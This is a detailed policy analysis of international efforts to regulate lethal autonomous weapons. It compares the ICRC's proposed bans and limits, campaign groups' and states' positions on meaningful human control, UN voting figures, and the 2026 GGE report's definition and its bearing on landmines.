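The ICRC has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2021. In its December 2025 position paper, it proposes banning two kinds of these weapons and putting five limits on the rest.

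The first ban covers weapons whose users cannot understand, predict and explain how they work and what they will do. Users need only "a reasonable degree of certainty", but they must know how the sensors work, what fits the target profile, and how the weapon might fail. The ICRC compares this with laser-guided bombs, whose users have to understand the guidance to judge how a smokescreen would affect it. The ban can depend on where a weapon is used as well as how it is designed. A weapon that is predictable in a desert may be unlawful in a town if its user doesn't know what else could trigger it there.

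It is unclear how much machine learning this would rule out. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) warns that "non-deterministic" AI, which can respond differently to the same input, greatly increases unpredictability. The position paper also says that weapons with machine learning are likely to be unpredictable, but its argument is strongest for software that keeps changing after launch. The argument is harder to apply to a camera that recognises tanks with a frozen model, which is probably a much more common case.

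The second ban covers weapons that target people. A person's legal status can depend on motives that no sensor measures. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who takes weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell them for himself, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it only as a request to talk, so even a perfect flag detector could not establish whether someone is surrendering. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC adds that police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that criminals and terrorists might acquire them.

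For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would limit the type of target, the time and area, the number of strikes and the situations of use, and would require supervision where feasible. The only permitted targets would be objects that are military by nature. Other objects, such as a hotel where troops are sleeping or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, are lawful targets only temporarily. The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge their status before the strike, and it may change in the meantime. These objects are also harder to recognise. The ICRC points out that a merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile of a military submarine, but a utility truck full of soldiers looks much like one full of fleeing civilians.

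This limit would restrict some armies more than others. An army whose enemy drives ordinary pickups could still attack them, but a person would have to choose each one. The limit also would not protect everyone near a lawful target. In the earlier example, the radar beside the hospital was military by nature wherever the enemy parked it, so the limit would not rule out an attack on it.

The limit on situations deals with that problem and is by far the strictest of the five. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It says much of today's practice already meets this standard. However, few land wars have many such places.

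The ICRC considers limits set before activation necessary, but says that instructions issued in advance "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions", because attackers must also call off a strike if they learn that it would be unlawful. An army that can choose between two autonomous weapons may therefore have to use the one it can recall. For weapons that nobody can recall, the ICRC wants a backup that disables them once they no longer serve their military purpose. The 1996 protocol on mines contains almost the same formula, and both versions leave the timing to the user. This weakness is less serious for autonomous weapons than for mines because of the separate limit on duration.

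### Extending the mine ban to other weapons

The clause that the ICRC proposed in August 2026 takes its central phrase from the Mine Ban Convention. The table compares the two.

| | Mine Ban Convention | ICRC clause |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | A munition on, under or near the ground | Any lethal autonomous weapon system |
| Trigger | "Presence, proximity or contact of a person" | "Presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or a target profile that represents people |
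| Test | What the maker designed the mine to do | Design or actual use |
| Forbidden acts | Use, development, production, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer | Development and use |
| Still lawful | A charge that an operator sets off | A weapon that fires only when a person approves the strike |

Besides automatic sentry guns, the ICRC's clause would ban a drone that searches for the heat of a human body. Because the clause covers use as well as design, it would also forbid an army to load a profile of people into a loitering munition built to attack tanks. The clause is narrower than the convention in that it doesn't mention stockpiling or transfer, so a state could apparently buy and store such weapons.

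Both rules depend on what triggers the weapon, regardless of who is likely to die. A weapon triggered by tanks is not banned, even though it may kill the crew. The ICRC considers this distinction familiar in weapons law, and notes that the bans on anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers did not stop armies from developing mines and lasers to use against equipment. For weapons aimed at people, the ban would in effect require at least human approval of each strike, as the convention already does for explosives on the ground.

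Because the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, its five limits would apply to anti-vehicle mines. Taken literally, the limits on targets and duration would rule out most pressure mines. The ICRC doesn't argue for this. It lists anti-vehicle mines among the technologies that remain lawful and says new rules would add to the existing weapons treaties. But if a treaty adopted the ICRC's definition and all its limits without exempting mines, the two sets of rules would differ much less.

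### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In 2013, Article 36 began promoting the idea of "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It explained in 2016 that this idea rests on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", isn't really in control either. A rule that required only a person's approval for each strike would satisfy the first premise, but could easily allow people to approve strikes without that clarity or awareness.

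The words "individual attacks" matter because the law requires a human judgement for each attack. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects. But a machine may not move on from one attack to the next, or set its own military objective, without a new human judgement.

Article 36 divided control into four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent to the people who use it.
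- The user has accurate information about the aim, the technology and the place.
- A person makes a timely judgement and can intervene in time.
- Somebody is accountable, including those who build the weapon and supply the information.

Predictability depends on the place as much as on the weapon. A commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land, but in equally complex places, a larger area or a longer operation means less control. For longer operations, Article 36 said that some ability to intervene "may be necessary", which is the closest it came to requiring active oversight.

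Article 36's later, simpler proposal, *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), asks that users sufficiently understand the weapon, including what would make it fire; evaluate where they will use it; and limit how long and over what area it operates. A weapon that prevents its users from doing these things would be illegal. The list leaves out the ability to intervene, although Article 36 did not mean to restate all its views there.

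The phrase has since spread beyond campaign groups. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the ICRC urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

### The campaign groups' positions

Human Rights Watch and Article 36 helped to found Stop Killer Robots, which helps explain why the three largely agree. Human Rights Watch also worked on the coalition's first treaty proposal, *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In the title, "fully autonomous weapons" means only those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, which leaves room for weapons that select their own targets within limits a person has set.

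Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) defines autonomous weapons about as broadly as the ICRC does. The coalition would regulate, rather than ban, those that don't target people and whose users can keep meaningful control. For that control, the user must understand the weapon and the place where it will be used, the weapon must be predictable and reliable, and the user must be able to limit how long and where it operates. The user should also be able to explain what happened after an attack.

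The policy on Stop Killer Robots' website would also ban weapons whose area, duration or type of target could change during a mission without human approval, a condition that the other groups do not spell out. A weapon designed to attack radars could strike several without approval for each one, but a human would have to approve before it started attacking generators.

The coalition objects to weapons that target people, however well they work. It argues that they reduce people to objects, even under meaningful human control, and that biased training data could make them most dangerous to groups that already suffer discrimination. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), it complains that the UN talks have concentrated on compliance with the law and risk neglecting the wider importance of human control. Arkin's argument that robots might one day obey the law better than soldiers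 therefore doesn't address the coalition's main objection.

Human Rights Watch wants the same two bans and has defended them partly on grounds of dignity. In a memo, it argued that machines can understand neither the value of a life nor what its loss means (Human Rights Watch, 2016). Unlike the others, it insists on human control at the time of attack.

How strict Human Rights Watch's demand is depends on when an attack begins. The ICRC's view is that it begins when someone activates the weapon, so a commander who sets careful limits just before a short mission has exercised control at the right time. If it begins when the weapon selects a target, Human Rights Watch is asking for something close to active oversight. In its 2025 statement to the UN talks, the group doesn't specify which it means.

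Human Rights Watch also objects to how states reason about context. Governments tend to say that a weapon needs less human control in an empty sea than in a city. Human Rights Watch would first ask how much control the user has, then where, if anywhere, that level of control is enough. The two methods would often give the same answer, but the second makes it harder to justify a weapon that nobody properly controls on the grounds that the sea around it is empty.

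| Group | Minimum for attacks on objects | When | Outright bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Five limits, with self-destruction where supervision isn't feasible | Before activation, and during operation where feasible | Unpredictable weapons and those that target people |
| Stop Killer Robots | Understanding of weapon and place; limits on time and area | Before activation, and whenever the mission's limits change | Weapons that do not allow meaningful control and those that target people |
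| Human Rights Watch | Meaningful but not absolute control | At the time of attack | The same two |
| Article 36 | Understanding of weapon and place; limits on time and area | Mainly before activation | Weapons whose users cannot meet these duties and those that target people |

The groups would disagree about the earlier mission over farmland. Article 36 and Stop Killer Robots might well accept the commander's checks and time limit. Human Rights Watch would probably worry that the commander's judgement was half an hour old when the weapon reached the truck. The mission would break the ICRC's limits because civilians lived in the area, so on this point the ICRC asks for more than Stop Killer Robots does.

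### Objections and replies

Critics say that meaningful human control is too vague to serve as a legal standard. Article 36, which has itself called the phrase a placeholder, answers that replacing "meaningful" with "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states agreed on what the word required. It has also made the same complaint about the British government's formula, "context appropriate human involvement", which it wrote "could mean almost anything".

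This shows that the rival phrases are no better, but the components have the same problem. It is unclear how well a user must understand a weapon to understand it "sufficiently". None of the groups gives a maximum number of minutes or square kilometres, whereas the law on anti-personnel mines sets exact figures for detectability and expiry. Those figures work because they describe the mine itself. A safe duration for a searching weapon depends on where it is searching, so a single figure for sea and city would be too strict for one or too loose for the other.

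Article 36 defends general rules by arguing that a short treaty can outlast particular technologies. For example, it would wait until the rule exists and experts can study how a machine-learning profile of a tank works before asking whether users can understand the profile sufficiently. In practice, each army's own lawyers would usually answer that question first. The ICRC considers such national reviews essential but insufficient, since states disagree about what the law already requires. The ICRC's own proposals are easier to apply, because a lawyer can usually say whether a target was a warship or a hotel but may struggle to say whether an officer understood an algorithm.

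Verification is a more serious problem. Article 36 itself points out that the same armed drone can be autonomous or not, depending on whether a separate computer or an operator directs it to the target. Inspectors can count anti-personnel mines and watch a state destroy them, but to check a drone they would need its software and a record of how its crew used it. Few armies would willingly show these to a rival.

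The groups mostly address how to hold someone responsible afterwards, rather than how to check compliance in advance. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots argues that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and it welcomes draft measures to help users understand their weapons. This would help an honest army investigate its own mistakes, but it offers much less to a government that suspects its neighbour of cheating. The law of war has always had this problem, since nobody can inspect a proportionality judgement in advance either, but that may not reassure states that fear being at a disadvantage.

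Some governments also fear losing their missile defences. Article 36 replies that systems such as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Aegis would remain lawful, because their users know what will trigger them, control where and for how long they operate, and aim them at weapons rather than people. This is a convincing defence of Article 36's own proposal.

The ICRC's proposed rule would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. Taken literally, it would forbid using Iron Dome in an autonomous mode to protect towns. The ICRC probably doesn't intend this, since it cites supervised defensive systems as examples of the restraint armed forces already show. A treaty would still need to say whether civilians must be absent from the whole defended area or only from the area that an interception could harm, including by falling debris.

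All four groups would ban the autonomous use of guns that defend a base against infantry, so an army that wanted to keep these guns would need a soldier to approve each attack.

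## What states ask for

Russia and Austria both want people to keep control of autonomous weapons. Austria would write this into a treaty, while Russia would let each state decide what control means. A list of governments for and against a treaty would put the two on opposite sides, but it wouldn't show what either expects of the soldier who launches the weapon. A few governments have been fairly precise about what they expect of that soldier, but many have said more about the form of a future agreement than about its content.

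### States that set no common minimum

Russia leaves the most to individual armies. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, its delegate said that human control is important for complying with the law, but that states should choose the "specific forms and methods" of that control. An army could then decide that activation alone was enough human control. Russia sees no need for new restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war.

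The United States has a much more detailed policy. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". American officials have said that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that it can be enough for a person to judge how, when, where and why to use a weapon without controlling it manually.

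The 2023 directive also requires something close to limits set before activation. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request the operator's input. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before entering service, although supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt. On paper, the directive is stricter than anything Russia proposes. However, it is an internal policy that the Pentagon can change without other countries' agreement.

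At the GGE's session in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations objected that this would not do enough to protect civilians. The proposed wording describes the user's attitude more than the user's power over the weapon, so a commander who honestly misjudged an unpredictable weapon might meet the standard. By September the United States was praising the group's explanation of "control and human judgment", in which "human" applies only to the judgement.

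A dispute over software contracts shows why the directive's wording matters. Shortly before the March session, the Department of War pressed the AI company Anthropic to relax its terms of use, which ban fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic declined, and the government designated it a "supply chain risk". Varella also quotes what is said to be the wording of OpenAI's agreement with the department. It bars using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The directive doesn't specify the level of judgement it requires, so that clause may rule out very little.

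China wants to ban some autonomous weapons, but its definition of them is extremely narrow. In papers it submitted to the GGE in 2018 and 2022, it listed five features that together make a weapon unacceptable:

- It is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention throughout its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns by itself and extends its abilities beyond what people expect.

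A buried anti-personnel mine arguably has the first four features and falls outside the ban only because it can't learn. A drone that searches for targets would also fall outside the ban if it had an off-switch. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, so China would give up little by accepting the ban.

The 2022 paper also described acceptable weapons, which people must be able to suspend at any time. This requirement is close to active oversight and stricter than what most Western governments ask for. But many weapons fit neither description, including a radar-hunting munition that can't be recalled and attacks only the signals in its library. China has said it could support a binding instrument when conditions are ripe. In a brief statement in September 2026, it backed further rules within the CCW but did not say how much control they should require.

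India mainly wants to avoid holding back technology. It told the September meeting that new rules should not impede legitimate research or stigmatise emerging technologies, and that states "inhabit different security realities". It would like the GGE to keep deliberating and to let states compare how they apply the agreed principles at home. Israel spoke about procedure and stressed that the report did not prejudge the nature of any future rules. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) named Israel, the United States and Russia as arms producers whose opposition weakened the outcome of the November conference. Türkiye rejects a demand for constant control.

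### States that accept control in advance

Britain's formula is "context appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI explained that this could mean real-time supervision or control through the weapon's settings, so Article 36's complaint that it could mean almost anything is a little unfair. But the policy doesn't say when settings are enough. In September 2026 Britain asked for a way forward with broad support and did not call for a treaty.

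France and Germany put more emphasis on what people do beforehand. In a joint 2022 paper, they and five other European states proposed to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Like China's list, this describes a weapon that few commanders would want, so the proposal is less strict than it sounds.

France's more recent concerns are more practical. It told the September meeting that experts still had to work on limiting a weapon's ability to change its own mission settings, on legal reviews of modified weapons, and on testing. Norway went further and wanted people to authorise any material change to the mission or the targets. Stop Killer Robots asks for almost the same thing, so on this point the campaign is fairly close to France, a major arms producer, and Norway, a NATO ally.

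Japan, South Korea and Australia are harder to classify, because their statements in 2026 dealt mostly with wording and procedure. Japan has said it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in September it called for rules that "can command consensus". South Korea stressed keeping all the major powers in the process. Australia is among the states that do not think direct control is always necessary. In 2023 all three joined the United States, Britain, Canada and Poland in proposing draft articles based on existing law. The articles treated limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area as ways to comply with that law.

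Australia also said that the GGE's definition was not meant to cover software that only gives information to a weapon system. Rules limited to autonomous weapons would therefore not apply when an officer has 20 seconds to approve a target a computer suggested, even though the officer may have less time to think than the commander who plans a radar-hunting mission.

### How much of the choice people must make

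The differences over human involvement were clearest in an argument about word order. At the GGE's last session, the draft definition excluded weapons whose users had themselves determined the "specific target or group of targets". The Chair suggested "specific group of targets", while the ICRC and several states preferred "group of specific targets".

Suppose a commander sees ten military trucks parked in a wood and sends a weapon to destroy any three of them. Under the Chair's wording, the commander has arguably determined a specific group, so the weapon would not count as autonomous and the rules would not apply. The other wording would exempt the weapon only if the commander had chosen the three trucks. Bangladesh made this argument, according to the United Nations' transcript of the session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The Chair replied that "group"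 would then be superfluous, since the text could refer to specific targets. Mexico proposed almost exactly that. It wanted to exempt a weapon only if people had chosen the targets themselves, and not if they had "merely defined the universe" from which the weapon would choose.

Bangladesh said that human control "should not end with defining a category of targets" and should extend to the specific targets that a weapon may attack. Taken literally, this would rule out every weapon that selects its own targets, including those that attack only radars or warships, which is stricter than what the ICRC or Stop Killer Robots asks for. Bangladesh may not have meant it so strictly, since it also said that it was not seeking a perfect definition and mainly wanted negotiations to start.

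Ireland was more concerned about time. It argued that the operator's original assessment of the target "degrades" the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. In the example of the trucks, the commander's choice may be sound for ten minutes, but by evening the soldiers may have left and farm workers may be loading timber beside the same trucks. Brazil proposed that the definition take account of the time and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland, Mexico, Panama and Nigeria supported the proposal. Germany was sympathetic because it wanted a broad definition. Cameroon, like Human Rights Watch, emphasized the moment of the strike, and said that designing and programming a system is not enough to establish meaningful control when the system uses force.

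Czechia did not want the definition to automatically cover air and missile defences, or the systems that protect vehicles from incoming rockets, because these have to react within seconds. The draft covered weapons that "can" attack without intervention. India wanted to limit this to weapons "designed to" do so, which Ireland and Mexico opposed. Their objection seems sound, because India's wording could exclude a drone designed for an operator but with an autonomous mode as a fallback.

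States' positions on the definition are imperfect evidence of how much control they want, because a definition only determines which weapons a rule covers. A state might want a broad definition with lenient rules or a narrow one with strict rules. Czechia's concern, for example, would largely disappear if the rules clearly allowed supervised missile defence.

### The positions compared

Austria says that "humans must always remain in control" and wants control both when engineers develop a weapon and when soldiers use it. It does not ask for approval of each strike, because it has accepted that some control can be indirect. Brazil wants a binding protocol but agrees with Australia that control need not always be direct. It regrets that the final report left out reliability, predictability and traceability and did not recognise a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit.

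Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013 and Egypt in 2014, years before most other states. In March 2026, Pakistan answered the objection that the term "human control" does not appear in existing law. It argued that safeguards should be judged by whether they can meet this century's challenges, not by the age of their wording. This is a good answer to lawyers' concerns about vocabulary, but it won't persuade a government that opposes the restriction itself.

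South Africa and the African Group, made up of the African states that are parties to the CCW, want a mandate to negotiate. The African Group supports a binding instrument and considers the Chair's draft of August 2026 a "sufficient foundation". Switzerland also wants binding rules but would accept a mix of legal and political commitments.

The table runs roughly from the loosest demands to the strictest.

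| State | Human involvement | When it applies | Weapons to ban | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Control in a form each state chooses | Each state decides | No new bans | No |
| India, Israel, Türkiye | No common minimum | Depends on the state | None specified | Not at present |
| United States | "Appropriate" judgement | Mainly in deciding how, when and where to use the weapon | Those that cannot comply with existing law | No |
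| United Kingdom | "Context appropriate" involvement | Before or during use | Those that cannot comply with existing law | No call for a treaty |
| Japan, South Korea, Australia | Involvement that varies with context | Before or during use | Those that cannot comply with existing law | No call for a treaty |
| France, Germany | Control largely through advance limits | Mostly before target selection | Those wholly outside human control | Open to an instrument |
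| Switzerland, South Africa, African Group | Control, at a level left to negotiation | Left to negotiation | Left to negotiation | Yes |
| Brazil | Control, not always direct | Depends on time and circumstances | Those with effects people cannot anticipate or limit | Yes |
| Pakistan, Egypt | Human control | Not fixed | Those without human control | Yes |
| China | Power to suspend the weapon at any time | During operation | Only those with all five features | When conditions are ripe |
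| Austria | Control at all times, sometimes indirect | Development and use | Those on the wrong side of a line still to negotiate | Yes |
| Bangladesh | People determine specific targets | Before each strike | None specified | Wants early negotiations |

China is near the strict end of the table only because of how it describes acceptable weapons. If the table ranked states by what they would ban, China would be near the top, with the less strict states.

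### Where states mention mines

Few governments mention mines when they discuss autonomous weapons. At the September meeting, 26 states commented on the GGE's work and none mentioned landmines. Norway came closest when it cited the talks of the early 2000s on explosive remnants of war, but only as a model for combining negotiations with meetings of experts. The conference's structure may be part of the reason mines are rarely mentioned, since one committee reviews the existing protocols, including the one on mines, and another deals with autonomous weapons.

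Most states that mention mines want to exclude them from rules on autonomous weapons. The United States and South Korea argued for this in May 2025. US Directive 3000.09 also excludes mines, along with unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand, but it doesn't explain why. As a result, a top-attack mine that detects tanks by sound and fires at them by itself probably avoids the senior review that a drone with similar sensors would need.

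Both countries remain outside the Mine Ban Convention, which may make them wary of any text that could reopen the subject. The United States also uses mines as a precedent, as in its 2019 example of the mined mountain pass. This fits awkwardly with the view that a contact mine is too simple to count as an autonomous weapon, because a weapon that simple would be a weak guide to how the law should treat more complicated ones.

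The definition also nearly came to cover mines without naming them. The Chair proposed adding a reference to the moment of engagement to deal with systems that "remain dormant for an extended period of time" after people have set their targets. Few weapons lie dormant for longer than mines. A state that wants to exclude mines would have to secure an explicit exemption or argue, as the United States does, that a pressure fuse does not identify anything.

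### Votes and head counts

The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes again in December. The table shows the figures for 2024 and 2025, along with the vote on the Mine Ban Convention held on the same day in 2025.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
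| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Mine Ban Convention, Assembly, December 2025 | 159 | 1 | 19 |

In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations. Burundi, Israel and the United States joined them in 2025 (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The American vote was the biggest change, because the United States had supported the resolution a year earlier. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. In autumn 2026, 163 states were in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

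The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine among the 15 states that abstained in 2024. The first four have since left the Mine Ban Convention, and Ukraine has tried to suspend it. Governments that fear a Russian attack seem reluctant to give up either kind of weapon. But of these six, only Poland abstained again in 2025, so their doubts about the resolution may have been weaker than their doubts about the mine ban. India, another of the 15, is not among the states that opposed or abstained in 2025, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

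Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, also counts states' positions. Its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 130 states had at some point expressed general support for a binding instrument, and that 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, wanted to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft text. Some of the 76 had never explicitly supported a binding instrument.

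A third figure, 98 states, comes from the review conference in November 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* announced it halfway through the meeting. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. The earlier figure of 130 covers years of statements in any forum, including those of states outside the CCW, so the difference doesn't mean that 32 states changed their minds.

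The totals also don't show how support is distributed. Automated Decision Research looked at the 26 states that spoke most often in March 2026. Thirteen of them, or half, supported a binding instrument, compared with about two thirds of all states. Eight did not, and five had not declared a position. Much of the growth in support for negotiating on the GGE's text came from a single statement by the African Group. Such a statement matters a lot politically, but it reveals little about what each member of the group thinks a drone operator should have to do.

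### Why a vote for a treaty says little about control

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) asked for very little. It called on the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations" and stressed the importance of "the role of humans in the use of force". Its opening affirms that the UN Charter, IHL and human rights law apply to these weapons. A state could vote for all of this and still believe that a human need only activate the weapon. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), called it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not reflect the majority's wish for urgent negotiations.

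Whether a rule is binding also doesn't determine how strict it is. A treaty might require states to keep "appropriate" human control and let them work out the rest, while a voluntary code might limit every autonomous weapon to one hour and one square kilometre. Bangladesh and Brazil both want negotiations, but Bangladesh says people should determine the specific targets, while Brazil accepts that control can sometimes be indirect. The United States opposes a treaty, but its own directive contains limits on time and area that many treaty supporters have never specified.

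States may also want a treaty for reasons that have little to do with soldiers and operators. Bangladesh described arms control as "a calculation of security" and early negotiations as a way to manage strategic risk. A country that can't afford to compete in autonomous weapons may welcome any rule that restrains richer armies, whatever level of human control it requires. South Africa presented the talks partly as a chance to revive multilateral disarmament.

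Opposition to a treaty can be just as hard to interpret. Singapore called a binding instrument the "gold standard" but argued that a premature one would achieve little if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. The Mine Ban Convention partly answers this objection, since most of the world joined without Russia or the United States. However, anti-personnel mines were cheap and many armies used them, so a ban could do a lot of good without the great powers. That is less true of advanced autonomous weapons, at least while a few countries make most of them.

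In December 2025 the Assembly did pass one resolution, on AI in nuclear command systems, demanding that "human control and oversight" be maintained. Only 118 states voted for it, with 9 against and 44 abstaining. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, though all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their votes probably had more to do with the politics of nuclear disarmament than with any wish to hand those decisions to a machine.

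## What 128 states agreed in 2026

On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had reached consensus on autonomous weapons. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public and that campaign groups were already accusing leading countries of stalling. The figure of 128 is the number of parties to the CCW. Consensus means that no state objected, so the announcement does not show that all 128 support the text.

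The text was the final report of the GGE, which had adopted it the evening before. Its core is a set of elements for a possible instrument, developed from the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research. Others wanted changes. The 18 December version of *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) warns that no part of it had consensus until all of it did. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the Chair explained his latest changes to observers in January. UNODA lists a further rolling text in June, a draft report in July and a revised draft on 3 September, one day before adoption. Because the wording kept changing until the end, a sentence in one of these drafts may not be in the report.

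### The test is what a weapon can do

Paragraph 25 describes the weapons the report covers. Legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the paragraph's opening in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. A lethal autonomous weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results, without "intervention by a human being operating the system".

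According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair stated for the record shortly before adoption that the group understood these words to refer to what a system can do, regardless of its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them.

This rules out India's suggestion that the text should cover only weapons "designed to" attack without intervention. A drone built for a pilot counts if it also has a mode in which it finds its own targets. On the Chair's reading, it seems to count even when the pilot flies it by hand throughout. This adds little work for a pilot who chooses every target, who can easily show that a person was in control. The extra work falls mainly on the army's testers and lawyers, who have to examine a mode the army may never intend to use.

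The word "capable" also applies to the reference to loss of life. A loitering munition that destroys an empty radar truck is still a lethal system because it could have killed a crew.

Under one sub-paragraph, paragraph 25 still covers a weapon if people have set only its potential targets or their characteristics, but may not cover it if they have determined a "specific group of targets". The Chair recorded that a particular formation identified by the planners is such a group, but a class of objects is not. The December text contained the rule on potential targets but no exception for specific groups.

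The Chair's explanations are hard to reconcile. If capability is the only test, a munition that can search for its own targets should count even when its crew sends it against one known column of tanks. Yet the exception depends on what the crew did, not on capability. A lawyer could treat capability as the general test and the exception as waiving that test for a single attack. The Chair said only that delegations should read the two sentences "together and consistently".

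### Whether the description covers mines

A top-attack mine fits every part of paragraph 25. Its sensors and its munition operate together, it recognises the sound and vibration of a vehicle, and it can kill the crew without anyone intervening. A mine with a remote off-switch still fits, because it can attack if nobody uses the switch.

A pressure-fused anti-vehicle mine fits the whole description, except possibly the word "identify". Its charge and fuse operate together, and a mine meant to break a tank's track can kill everyone in a car. A government could not exclude such mines by arguing that they are obstacles laid to delay an enemy, because the Chair ruled out arguments from purpose. The United States can still claim that a contact mine cannot identify a target, because the capability test allows arguments about what the fuse can do. The ICRC, which counts such mines as autonomous weapons,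 would reject that claim.

The exception for specific groups probably doesn't cover mines. Suppose scouts see 12 enemy tanks on a road, and engineers lay mines across it an hour ahead of them. The commander has identified a particular formation, as in the Chair's example. But the mines respond to any heavy traffic, so if a grain lorry arrives first, a mine will attack it. The argument for exempting the mines would be stronger if the engineers could arm them only as the column passed the last junction and disarm them ten minutes later, but few minefields work like that.

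The report therefore leaves the status of mines open. Neither the opening of paragraph 25 nor the Chair's recorded understandings mention them. Türkiye noted that sub-paragraph C leaves room for future understandings. The December version of that provision referred to "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". On a plain reading, paragraph 25 covers sensor-fused mines, but it is doubtful whether it covers pressure mines.

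Under the December text, states should limit how long a weapon operates and ensure that people can deactivate it in time or that it destroys or disables itself. A hand-laid anti-tank mine with no timer meets neither condition, although the 1996 protocol on mines permits it. If states made these measures binding and did not exempt mines, an instrument written with drones in mind would regulate such a mine more strictly than mine law does.

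### Where the weapon begins and ends

Sari argues that the opening of paragraph 25 leaves key questions unresolved. Earlier drafts referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, which he reads as meaning that a component was part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would not be part of the weapon. The phrase "operating together", which replaced "functionally integrated", does not make this distinction. The Chair told delegations that the new phrase had the same meaning and avoided terms they might understand differently, but Sari doubts that the meaning is the same.

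The difference matters most in a network. One sensor may detect a vehicle, a second may confirm it, and a computer elsewhere may assign it to the nearest launcher. For the next vehicle, the sensors and the launcher may all be different. Sari concludes that it may not be possible to say in advance which equipment makes up the autonomous weapon. The capability test widens the problem, since a sensor might count merely because it could contribute to an attack. States that are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must legally review new weapons, and it is unclear whether they would now have to review equipment that is not a weapon.

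A single buried mine raises none of these difficulties, though a networked minefield might. For human control, the problem is the phrase "a human being operating the system". An analyst might confirm that an object is a tank without knowing which launcher, if any, will fire at it. One government could say that a person intervened, so the weapon is not autonomous. Another could say that the analyst operated a sensor and that nobody operated the system. The agreed text would support either reading. Sari still calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough and doesn't regard a broad description as a flaw in itself.

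### What changed after December

The December text said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful, and listed the measures states "should" take to ensure it. The table compares that version with what was on record in September, and separates the adopted report from the drafts from earlier the same week.

| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | September 2026 |
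|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Adopted report: control and human judgment |
| Target type, duration and area | States should limit them | Draft: people can limit them |
| Number of strikes | States should limit it | Draft: left out |
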